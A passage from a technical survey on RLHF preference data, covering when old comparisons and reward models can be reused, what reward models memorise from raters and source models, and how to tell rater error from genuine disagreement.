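| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | 7.2% | 4.9% | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 23% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 22% |

Llama 3, the strongest of the five, gained three times as much from its own pairs as from the borrowed ones. The other four did better with borrowed pairs, although Pythia got worse with either. Sun and colleagues suggest that a weak model seldom writes a good answer, so it learns little about good answers from comparisons between its own.

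The comparisons that help a model most in one round of training can help it least in the next, as happened with Zephyr. After one round on UltraFeedback, a second round on UltraFeedback pairs added only 3.0 points, while a second round on Zephyr's own pairs added 12.5. Pairs written by Llama 3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied, added 5.4 points in the first round and 8.6 in the second.

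*InCo-DPO* (2025) found much the same division. A basic Mistral model learned more from the answers of the far stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than from its own, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already been extensively tuned, did better with their own. In *CroCo* (2026), DPO on another model's pairs improved EuroLLM-9B by at most 1.7 points and often not at all, far less than its own pairs did. The paper attributes the gap to who wrote the answers, not to their quality, but quality may have played a part because the other model, aya-3B, was about a third of the size.

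*SIMPLEMIX* (2025) proposes that a model's own pairs help mainly on tasks with a correct answer, such as mathematics, and make little difference on open-ended ones. The results for Llama 3 don't fit this well, because its own pairs helped it far more on AlpacaEval, which consists largely of open-ended requests. The paper's suggestion to mix the model's own pairs with existing ones is easier to accept. A developer can generate one batch of answers before training, have them labelled and add them to the existing set, which costs less than labelling new answers throughout training.

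Preference labels can be biased even when the answers are new. In *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025), every method did better when trained on pairs of the model's own answers, but the reward model that picked the winners gave long answers higher scores, and the tuned models became wordier. If a developer trains a reward model on old comparisons and then uses it to label new pairs, the new labels can reproduce the old raters' quirks.

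### Reusing a reward model on a different policy

A developer might also keep an old reward model, or download someone else's, and tune a new policy against it. Malik and colleagues used PPO to tune one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, against each of 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before tuning, and DPO on the Tulu comparisons raised its average to 60.3. PPO with reward models that matched the policy worked about as well as DPO, though those models' RewardBench 2 scores ranged widely, from 49.8 to 68.5.

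Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores barely helped. These had started from a different model from the policy, such as Llama 3.1 Instruct, or had learned only from the Skywork comparisons, whose prompts differed from those in the PPO run. The starting model mattered more than the prompts. This is surprising because Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tulu 3 share a base model and differ only in later training. All the reward models used the policy's tokenizer (the scheme for splitting text into pieces), so a tokenizer mismatch can't explain the drop. Weakening the KL penalty did not remove it.

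Benchmark scores predicted results much better for best-of-N sampling than for PPO. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers. This is probably because best-of-N only chooses among answers that the policy already writes, while PPO moves the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a good reward model and use it to train one from their own model. Developers can then reuse the comparisons and pay again only for computing.

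The reward model may not always need to come from the same family as the policy it trains. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct tuned against each of five existing reward models, most of them from other families. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 23.7 to between 41.2 and 51.7. The Skywork 8B reward model, which is built on Llama 3.1, raised it to 50.0, no better than several of those from other families. But on Arena-Hard, which has harder prompts, four of the five lowered the score. The damage from a mismatch seems to depend on the policy and the test, and Malik and colleagues studied only one policy.

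### Deciding whether to reuse an old set

Reusing old comparisons saves money and gives the reward model examples of mistakes that the new model seldom makes. A reward model trained without those examples may fail to penalise the mistakes if tuning brings them back. Old comparisons also keep the standard consistent between releases, so that a chatbot's manner doesn't change merely because the developer hired different raters.

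That stability preserves the old raters' quirks along with their good judgement. Old comparisons can also be too crude, because a strong new model may already write better answers than either of the two compared. In their review of the field, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) conclude that small, high-quality datasets often work better than large, stale ones.

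On this evidence, old comparisons are most useful for training a reward model, alongside some new ones, and least useful for DPO on a model that already writes better answers than those in the comparisons. Meta divided its data similarly for Llama 3.

Sun and colleagues offer a test that takes little compute for deciding whether to run DPO on the old pairs or on the new model's own. The new model writes two answers to each prompt in the old set, and a judge compares each of them with each of the two old answers. If the new answers win more than half of these comparisons, the developer should train on the model's own pairs. Following this rule, the researchers would have chosen the better set in 14 of the 15 cases where they compared the two under DPO. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own pairs. Its answers won 58% of the comparisons, but the old pairs still helped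 more. A judge that favors long answers would distort the test.

A developer can test whether the old comparisons still work by training a reward model on them and measuring its accuracy on a few hundred newly labelled pairs of answers from the new model. Labelling 400 pairs might cost $400 and would give a margin of error of about 4.5 points at 70% accuracy. A fall from 70% on held-out old comparisons to 55% on the new ones would therefore be too large to blame on chance. Accuracy could also fall only because the new answers are closer in quality and harder to tell apart, so a second rater should label the same pairs. If the raters agree with each other far more often than the reward model agrees with them, the old set is probably the problem.

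The developer can also use the same 400 labels to find a particular shortcut. If the longer answer won 90% of the old comparisons but wins only 40% of the new ones, a reward model trained on the old pairs is likely to overrate long answers. The developer can then drop or rebalance those pairs before tuning anything.

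## What does a reward model memorise from its raters and its dataset?

A developer who suspects that a reward model overrates long answers can test for that. Other quirks are harder to guess, such as the tastes of one batch of raters or the style of one of the models whose answers they compared. A reward model can learn a quirk as a general rule and apply it to new pairs of answers. It can also memorise individual comparisons, getting them right only because it trained on them.

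### Measuring memorisation one comparison at a time

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, separated the two with a measure called counterfactual memorisation. For each comparison, they took the average probability that reward models gave to the rater's choice when the comparison was in their training data, and subtracted the average when it was not:

$$\text{memorisation} = \mathbb{E}\left[P(\text{rater's choice}) \mid \text{trained on it}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[P(\text{rater's choice}) \mid \text{held out}\right]$$

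Suppose a rater asks how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth and picks a one-line answer over a careful list of eight steps. Reward models that trained on this comparison give her choice an 85% chance, and the others give it 30%. The memorisation score is 0.55, because nothing in the rest of the data would have led a model to expect her choice. Two more invented comparisons show why the score isn't enough by itself:

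| Comparison | Trained on it | Held out | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line beats eight careful steps | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| A correct answer beats gibberish | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| One of two near-identical answers wins | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

The reward models reliably get the gibberish comparison right and have learned nothing from the near-identical one, yet both comparisons score 0.02. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore analysed all three numbers for every comparison.

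They used two public datasets in which people chatted with AI models and judged the answers to their own prompts. The makers of both wanted raters from varied backgrounds and recorded a good deal about them.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment (English part) |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,396, in 38 countries | About 770, in India and the United States |
| Comparisons | About 57,900 | About 137,000 |
| Source of the answers | 21 models in the first turn, then only the winning model | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct throughout |
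| What raters recorded | A score from 1 to 100 for each answer | The best of four answers |

For each dataset, the researchers trained 25 reward models, leaving out a different fifth of the raters each time. Each comparison was therefore used to train 20 models and withheld from the other five. The researchers included or left out all of a rater's comparisons together, because a model trained on only some of them could have learned that rater's tastes and then seemed to generalise to the rest.

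The reward models had 1 billion parameters and were deliberately overtrained, for three epochs. Accuracy on unseen comparisons peaked after the first epoch, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on Community Alignment, then fell to 63% and 69% by the end of the third. This is more evidence against a second pass over human labels, though the decline was much milder than the collapse Cohere reported. A model stopped after one epoch would probably have memorised less.

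On the other hand, the researchers trained only LoRA adapters with 2% of the parameters, and most earlier work found that adapters memorise less than full training does. The held-out averages are also noisy because each comes from only five models. A smaller repeat of the experiment on a 3-billion-parameter model gave strongly correlated scores. The larger model memorised slightly more and did little better on unseen comparisons. Results at these two sizes are weak evidence about the 70-billion-parameter reward models that some developers use.

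Few comparisons had large memorisation scores. The densest cluster contained comparisons that the reward models got right whether or not they had trained on them.

### Clear-cut preferences

To find out what the memorised comparisons had in common, Verhoeven and colleagues labelled each answer with 84 features, such as its length, its politeness and whether it refused the request. They trained a small neural network to predict the three numbers from these features and from what the datasets recorded about raters and models. They then used SHAP, a standard technique, to divide each prediction among the input features. In the table, a larger number means that a group of features moved the prediction more.

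| Features | PRISM, trained on | PRISM, held out | Community, trained on | Community, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote each answer | 0.47 | 0.44 | – | – |
| Strength of the preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behaviour | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| The rater's background | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

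These are associations, since the researchers did not edit any answers to test whether a feature caused the effect. The features explain about 39% of the variation in memorisation scores on PRISM and 33% on Community Alignment.

In PRISM, the gap between a rater's scores for two answers shows how strongly they prefer one, so scores of 90 and 20 show a much clearer preference than 61 and 58. The reward models did better on training comparisons with wider gaps, but on held-out comparisons the gap made almost no difference except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation because they think an ideal reward model would handle obvious cases with general rules and memorise only subtle or controversial ones.

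The researchers suggest that the Bradley–Terry loss is responsible, since a model can keep lowering it by widening margins that are already wide. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same loss produces the largest updates on comparisons the model still gets wrong. A more direct candidate on PRISM is a term the researchers added to the loss, following Meta's recipe for Llama 2, that depends on the gap between the rater's scores. Meta had found that this term helps with clearly different answers and hurts with similar ones.

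They used no such term on Community Alignment, where they had to estimate how strong a preference was from cases where several raters saw the same answers. If those raters disagreed, the same pair appears in the data with opposite labels, and no reward model can get both right. Some of the link between clear preferences and good training scores is therefore unavoidable.

It is also doubtful that memorising close calls would be an improvement. The label on a 61–58 comparison is close to a coin flip, so a model that memorised it would mostly be learning chance. Memorising close calls is easier to justify for controversial questions, where a rater may have had a definite reason for a narrow choice. More worryingly, strong preferences in held-out comparisons were hardly easier to predict than weak ones once the other features were accounted for, so the reward models had learned little about what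 made people feel strongly.

### Which model wrote the answer

On PRISM, the best predictor of memorisation was which models had written the two answers. The reward models did not receive this information, but each of the 21 models that wrote answers has a recognisable style. The reward models ranked these 21 much as the raters did, with a rank correlation between 0.81 and 0.85. A reward model can therefore do well on this dataset by recognising which model wrote each answer and choosing the answer from the model that raters generally prefer.

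Judging answers by which model wrote them fails when a rater picks the weaker model's answer. The reward models did much worse on held-out comparisons of this kind but only moderately worse on those they had trained on, which suggests that they had memorised the exceptions. They also did worse when both answers came from the same model, where authorship couldn't help them choose.

That last case matters most for tuning, because in reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling every answer comes from the same policy. A reward model that has mainly learned to tell good models from bad ones has little basis for ranking those answers.

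*CHARM* (2025) gives a way to check for this kind of favouritism. Researchers use a reward model to score many models' answers to the same prompts, then calculate how often each model would beat each of the others. They compare these win rates with those implied by people's votes on Chatbot Arena. If a model wins far more often under the reward model's scores than under people's votes, the reward model probably overrates that model's style.

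### Who made the choice

All the answers in Community Alignment come from one source, and the raters' background had the second-largest effect, after the strength of the preference. Most of the effect of background came from people with at most a secondary education. The reward models did badly on these raters' comparisons when they were held out of training, but well after training on them. These raters differed from the others in that nearly all had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which the dataset's makers ran to reach less educated people. Their English was no weaker, and they discussed much the same topics. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models memorised an artefact of how the data was collected.

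The experiment's design suggests a slightly different reading, in which the reward models may have applied the majority's preferences to the second wave of raters and learned that group's own comparisons one by one. When the researchers held out one of these raters, most of the others from the second wave stayed in the training data. A model that had learned to recognise the wave and its tastes should have done well on the missing person's choices, but the models did badly. Careless labelling in the second wave would produce the same result.

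The clearest evidence that models can learn patterns specific to individual annotators comes from an older paper, *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019). It studied three datasets of questions and sentences that paid annotators had written to test language understanding. The researchers first told BERT, an early language model, who had written each example. Accuracy rose on all three datasets, including from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions.

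The researchers then trained BERT to identify which annotator wrote a given text. For the five most prolific writers of CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, its F1 score (a measure that combines missed and false identifications) was between 0.76 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect. They also tested BERT on examples by annotators whose work it had never seen. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random test set of the same size. Results on CommonsenseQA were mixed. The effects on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs, were small, perhaps because it has over 400,000 examples and no annotator wrote more than a tenth of them.

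Geva's annotators wrote the text that the model had to judge, whereas raters of preference data choose between answers that a machine wrote. In PRISM and Community Alignment, the raters also wrote the prompts, so a reward model could recognise them by their style. But both answers follow the same prompt, so recognising a rater helps only if the model has also learned her tastes, for instance that the person who never uses capital letters likes short answers. When a developer supplies the prompts, they don't reveal the rater's style. Geva's figures are therefore a poor guide to how much a reward model gains from recognising its raters, though they show that a few prolific contributors make the problem worse.

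### General rules and memorised exceptions

The reward models followed a general rule that favoured longer or more complex answers, so they usually predicted the rater's choice without having seen the comparison when it fit that rule. They had to memorise comparisons in which the rater had chosen the simpler answer. In PRISM, the comparisons with the highest memorisation scores tended to have very short preferred answers, some only one word long.

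Refusals followed the same pattern. The reward models readily predicted that raters would choose answers that did what they asked, but mostly had to memorise the cases where raters preferred a refusal. The models also had to memorise preferences for answers in languages other than English, which are rare in PRISM.

The reward models did worse on held-out comparisons where only the winning answer accepted the user's framing without question, so they had not learned to prefer such answers in general. This result goes against the common worry that reward models learn to reward flattery. Other signs of flattery made little difference either way.

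Memorised exceptions make a reward model look more accurate than it is. It correctly gives high scores to short answers and refusals that raters preferred in its training data, but it scores responses to new prompts by length and compliance, and a policy can exploit both during tuning.

### Reading the preferences off a dataset

A developer can also look for quirks in the comparisons before training anything on them. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracted one list from the other in each pair. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds its input from a few active parts, broke these differences into 32 features, about four of which were active for each pair. GPT-5 looked at examples of each feature and wrote a description, such as "uses emojis". A regression then estimated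 how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

The method separates what a dataset could measure from what its raters preferred. Raters for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. But PRISM's answers differ mainly in tone and in whether the model engages with the question, probably because they came from 21 models. Community Alignment's answers differ in content, such as luxury versus budget travel, because they came from a single model prompted to give four answers with diverse values. If no answer in a dataset takes a religious view, the ratings can't show whether people want one, however many raters there are.

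Some of the preferences Movva and colleagues found are plainly accidents. In Community Alignment, answers that stressed sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. Three quarters of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation. In the examples, sustainability usually had nothing to do with the prompt. A reward model trained on this data could learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, even when the user asked about it.

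Other preferences reverse from one dataset to the next. When visitors to Chatbot Arena voted, a refusal lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points, but the raters of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data marked down answers that went along with violent or illegal requests. Jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit but less likely in the Anthropic data. Developers often pool such datasets. A reward model can then fit the pooled labels by learning to recognise which dataset a prompt seems to come from, the kind of artefact that Verhoeven and colleagues describe.

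Movva's features also show the tastes of individual raters. Community Alignment's raters strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs overall, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Raters differed more on this feature than on any other.

On average, the features achieved about two thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. Some raters explained their choices in writing, and 60% of these explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. The features only correlate with raters' choices, but Movva and colleagues point out that a reward model can learn a feature whether or not it caused anyone's choice.

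The descriptions are still best treated as leads to follow up. When Verhoeven and colleagues reimplemented the method, they had trouble reproducing the published features and got many near-duplicates. Changing the autoencoder's settings or the model that produced the lists of numbers did not solve the problem.

### Quirks that no rater supplied

A reward model keeps some of the leanings of the language model it was built on. Malik and colleagues had reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen score answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. They compared rankings because the reward models' scales differ. Each family of reward models ranked text from its own base model, or from close relatives, higher than the other families ranked the same text. All the reward models scored the same answers, so differences in answer quality can't explain this pattern.

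The lean was slight but statistically significant, and it persisted when the researchers grouped the reward models by their training data. The data also had an effect. Reward models trained on the Tulu comparisons, some of which involve answers by a Tulu model, favoured Tulu's text more than those trained on the Skywork comparisons did.

Reward models inherit more than style. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score every entry in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to what the greatest thing ever is. An earlier study had used this question on two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma ranked versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama ranked versions of "Freedom" highest.

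Across the ten models and 27 variations on that question, models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, while those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The pattern reversed in 27 more variations that asked for the worst thing instead. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the underlying language models, even before instruction tuning. It appeared again when they trained their own reward models from both bases with identical data and settings, and they describe it as surprisingly durable as they added preference data.

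One-word answers are unlike ordinary use, and Movva and colleagues question how well this kind of test applies to realistic prompts. Still, a developer who trains a new base model on old comparisons should not expect to reproduce the old reward model, even if the labels haven't changed.

### What a random test set misses

Developers often choose their test comparisons at random. Every prolific rater, source model and recruitment wave then appears in both the training set and the test set, so whatever the reward model has memorised about them raises its test score.

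Suppose one rater supplied a quarter of a dataset, and the reward model has learned to recognise her prompts and her tastes. It predicts 90% of her test comparisons correctly and 70% of everyone else's, so its accuracy on a random test set is 75%. If the developer removes all of her comparisons and retrains the model, its accuracy on them might fall to 55%. Most of that 35-point drop comes from losing what the model had learned about her in particular, which doesn't help it predict other people's preferences.

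Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing on groups of raters, or on source models, that are absent from the training data. They cite RewardBench 2 as a sign of how much familiar material can inflate a reward model's score. Most of its prompts are new, and leading models scored about 20 points lower on it than on its predecessor. Some of that drop occurs because guessing earns about 25% on the new test and 50% on the old one.

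A hold-out test reveals only the quirks specific to whatever it holds out. Verhoeven's experiment held out raters, but its training data always included the 21 models that wrote PRISM's first answers, so it can't show how the reward models would judge answers from a new model. A developer could test this by choosing one of the 21, removing every comparison that includes its answers, retraining, and testing on the removed comparisons. Another check takes less compute because it needs no retraining. If accuracy is much lower on pairs where both answers come from the same model than on pairs from different models, the reward model has probably been relying on which model wrote each answer.

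Holding out a collection wave for testing can reveal changes in recruitment, instructions or vendor. If the model is trained on the earlier waves and tested on the latest, the test also resembles how developers use the data. But these tests won't detect flawed instructions if every rater in every wave worked under them.

A drop in accuracy may mean that the reward model had memorised a quirk, or only that some people's examples are harder than others'. Geva and colleagues found that some annotators' held-out examples were easier than a random test set. To tell the two explanations apart, they moved between 10% and 30% of one annotator's examples back into the training set while keeping the set the same size. Accuracy on the rest of that person's examples rose by 10 to 20 points on both of the smaller datasets, whereas it should have changed little if the examples were inherently difficult.

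The same test works for raters of preference data. If the reward model's accuracy jumps after it has seen a few of one rater's choices, she differs from the other raters in a consistent way. But the test does not show whether that difference is a bad habit or a legitimate opinion.

These hold-outs can't reveal biases inherited from the base model, because every retrained reward model starts from that same base. A developer can look for these biases by training a second reward model from a different base on the same comparisons, then reading the pairs on which the two models disagree. This takes computing time but no new labels.

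## When raters disagree, is it error or a real difference of opinion?

Raters disagree partly because they make mistakes and partly because they want different things. A dataset with one label per pair can't show how much of the disagreement comes from each, even though the remedies for the two conflict. Collecting more votes on a pair cancels out careless mistakes, but on a question of taste it only shows what the majority likes.

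### Four reasons for the same choice

In an example from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer is 356 words long and the other is 53. Suppose a rater picks the long one. She may have misread an answer or clicked the wrong button. She may have had no settled view and decided on the spot, so she might choose differently tomorrow. The instructions may have been unclear, so that she took "helpful" to mean thorough when the developer meant quick to read. Or she may prefer detailed answers.

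The label is identical in all four cases, but she would behave differently if the developer showed her the pair again:

| Reason for the choice | If she judges the pair again | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | She usually picks the answer she really prefers | Collect more labels |
| No settled view | She may switch, depending on wording, order or mood | Record a tie or drop the pair |
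| Unclear prompt or instructions | She usually sticks to her own reading | Rewrite them |
| Settled taste or value | She repeats her choice | Keep both preferences |

Asking a rater to judge the same item again can reveal slips and unsettled views, but it can't distinguish a misunderstanding of the instructions from a real preference, because the rater would repeat either one. To tell those two apart, the developer has to rewrite the instructions and see whether agreement improves.

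### Asking the same rater twice

Suppose 60% of raters choose answer X over answer Y. Perhaps everyone prefers X but picks the wrong answer 40% of the time, or perhaps nobody makes mistakes and 40% of raters prefer Y. In either case, two different raters agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52), so we can't tell which explanation is right by comparing raters with one another.

Asking each rater twice does. If everyone prefers X and errs 40% of the time, a rater repeats her own choice only 52% of the time. If the split reflects real preferences, she repeats it 100% of the time. Real raters probably fall somewhere in between. Let p be one rater's chance of choosing X. Then

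$$\text{self-agreement} - \text{agreement between raters} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

where the variance is taken across raters. It is zero when every rater has the same chance of choosing X. When 60% of raters always choose X and 40% never do, it is 0.24, which gives the gap of 48 points.

Few preference datasets include repeat judgements. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test in which people compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Three days later, ten of them repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% for the 46 pairs where they had first called one answer much better and 59% for the 29 pairs where they had called it slightly better, but with so few pairs, that difference could be due to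 chance.

Each rater's answers were compared only with her own, so differences between people can't explain the changes. If a rater departs from her usual choice at random, 68% self-agreement means she makes her usual choice about 80% of the time. The 68% figure may be too high if some participants remembered their first answers, and too low if a move to "about the same" counted as a change.

### Agreement between raters and the accuracy ceiling

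Many more projects report how often different raters agree. To convert that rate into an accuracy, suppose that every pair has a better answer and that each rater picks it with probability q, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate a is

$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad q = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 73% of the time. If one answer in each pair is better and raters make independent errors at the same rate, each rater chose the better answer about 84% of the time. A perfect reward model would then score only about 84% on a test with one rater's label per pair, because the other 16% of the labels would be wrong.

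The ceiling on a reward model's accuracy is lower if some pairs are harder than others. Suppose raters all agree on 46% of pairs and split evenly on the rest. Two raters would still agree 73% of the time overall, but no reward model could predict more than 73% of their choices, since it could only guess on the evenly split pairs. For any agreement rate, the ceiling lies between this case and the one where all pairs are equally hard.

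In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured human agreement on easy and hard pairs of answers. They had 20 graduate-level students compare answers to 50 questions, with different people judging the two presentation orders of each pair. The judgements conflicted on 14.5% of the easy pairs, where the answers came from models of very different ability, and on 33.2% of the hard pairs, where one model had written all the answers. The table also includes two rates they cite, for the public datasets MT-Bench and AlpacaFarm.

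| Comparisons | Agreement between raters | Highest accuracy on single labels |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 63% | 63–75% |
| AlpacaFarm | 66% | 66–78% |
| Feng and colleagues, answers from one model | 67% | 67–79% |
| OpenAI, summaries of Reddit posts | 72% | 72–83% |
| InstructGPT | 73% | 73–84% |
| Feng and colleagues, answers from different models | 86% | 86–92% |

The conversion is only rough where raters can call a tie, but it shows that an accuracy figure means little by itself. InstructGPT's reward model predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters it had trained on, which could be close to the highest accuracy possible or nearly 12 points below it. In the study by Feng and colleagues, the ceiling on accuracy is lower for answers from a single model than for answers from different models. A reward model has to rank answers from a single model during tuning.

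These limits are the same for error and for opinion, as long as the reward model's input doesn't identify the rater. If it does, the model can predict real differences of opinion, so its maximum accuracy rises, but it still can't predict slips.

A developer can also raise the ceiling by testing against the majority vote of several raters. If three raters are each right 84% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 93% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found a smaller benefit in practice. Taking the majority of three labels raised the raters' agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, though the researchers also made errors.

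Discussion helped more. The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time on one set of summaries, but about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. This suggests much of the disagreement came from details one person had overlooked, although some researchers may just have given in.

### What raters disagree about

Judging a summary is a fairly narrow task, and people may differ more about answers to open-ended requests. Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets of such requests. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of answers with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 with three to five. Raters favoured opposite answers in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, leaving out cases where nobody had more than a slight preference.

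The researchers then read samples of the contested pairs and noted every likely cause. These were the main ones:

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

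When a prompt is unclear, raters can disagree without either being wrong. For example, given the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one model introduced itself as a database server and another displayed a command prompt. Both are fair readings of the request.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than rater error. Their evidence is indirect, because they inferred the causes by reading the answers. If one answer is long and the other short, length looks like a plausible cause of the disagreement even when a rater clicked the wrong button. Three of the researchers classified the same examples and agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect).

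Careless mistakes are still unlikely to explain all the disagreement. In 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, some raters strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other. A rater could give a strong rating in the wrong direction by mistake, but probably not that often.

### Raters with no settled view

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many labels express no preference. They draw on decades of survey research, including Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people's answers to the same political question often changed almost at random between interviews. People answer to be cooperative, or build an opinion from whatever the question brings to mind.

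To look for this in AI data, the researchers searched PRISM and PluriHarms for similar prompts that the same person had rated. They counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| What people rated | How good an answer was | How harmful a prompt was |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 of 683 (20%) | 240 of 673 (36%) |
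| Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The PRISM figures are hard to interpret. The similarity measure compared prompts, but raters scored answers, and two answers to the same prompt can deserve different scores. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers. The much higher median probably comes from a wider search, described in an appendix, which found about 44,000 pairs with similar prompts and counted 55% of them as inconsistent. PRISM's raters scored several models' answers to each opening prompt, so many of those pairs are probably ordinary judgements that one answer was better than another.

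Stronger evidence comes from 44 cases in which a person gave scores at least 15 points apart to exactly the same prompt and answer from the same model. One rater scored the same routine reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference and 14 reflected opinions made up on the spot. But they selected these cases because the scores differed, and they don't report how many exact repeats received stable scores, so we can't tell how common the problem is.

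PluriHarms avoids the confusion over answers because people rated only prompts. But its 673 pairs of ratings come from just seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that in four of those, one prompt was more harmful than the other. For the three pairs they considered equivalent, the two ratings differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time and by more than 30 points 17% of the time.

One person rated the harmfulness of a request to override a reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0. The two versions may not be fully equivalent, since the first mentions ignoring alarms and people on average rated it 15 points more harmful.

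### Could working conditions shift everyone's judgement?

Raters' unsettled views do less damage if they vary in different directions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that working conditions could push these views in the same direction. Raters under strain, perhaps because they also review disturbing material, might come to favour answers that offer immediate emotional comfort.

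In the paper, the reward is r(x, y | s), where s is the rater's state when she judges answer y to prompt x. A reward model isn't given s, so it learns an average over whatever states were common during labelling. If those states vary independently around a normal level, their effects tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, but not if the whole workforce is under strain for months. Agreement checks would miss this problem because the raters would agree with one another.

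Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's proposal sets out five predictions and a plan for testing them, but contains no new data. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderators, and much less from people who compare answers.

Stiennon and colleagues had a simple check for changes in raters' standards over time. Most batches included comparisons between a summary from a baseline model and one written by a person. A change in how often raters chose the human summary would have suggested that their standards had shifted, but the rate stayed roughly constant. This check would not detect an influence on their standards that was present from the first day.

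### Averaging the disagreement away

If most disagreement is error, it makes sense to combine the raters' votes. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to do this that accounts for each rater's reliability. Their method assumes that every item has one correct answer and that each rater has their own error rates. It starts with the majority's answers, estimates each rater's accuracy against them, and then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to accurate raters. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates stop changing much.

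Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time. The first picks X and the other two pick Y. Her vote multiplies the odds in favour of X by 0.9/0.1, or 9, while each of the other two votes divides them by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If the odds started even, they are now 4 to 1, so there is an 80% chance that the outvoted rater is right.

The method needs several raters to judge at least some of the same pairs. It treats any consistent minority as mistaken. If a rater reliably prefers short answers and most others prefer long ones, the method estimates that she is usually wrong. Once her estimated accuracy falls below 50%, it counts her vote for the short answer as evidence for the long one. Noise-corrected training losses, which use estimated error rates to adjust the training itself, have the same problem.

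Most developers train a Bradley–Terry reward model on everyone's labels together, without estimating error rates. This also combines votes, though less obviously. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. They proved that, with hidden context, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen answers and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

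Borda counts can overrule a majority. If 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, then B wins even though most raters prefer A.

| Answer | Raters who prefer it to each rival | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% over B, 60% over C | 60% |
| B | 40% over A, 100% over C | 70% |
| C | 40% over A, 0% over B | 20% |

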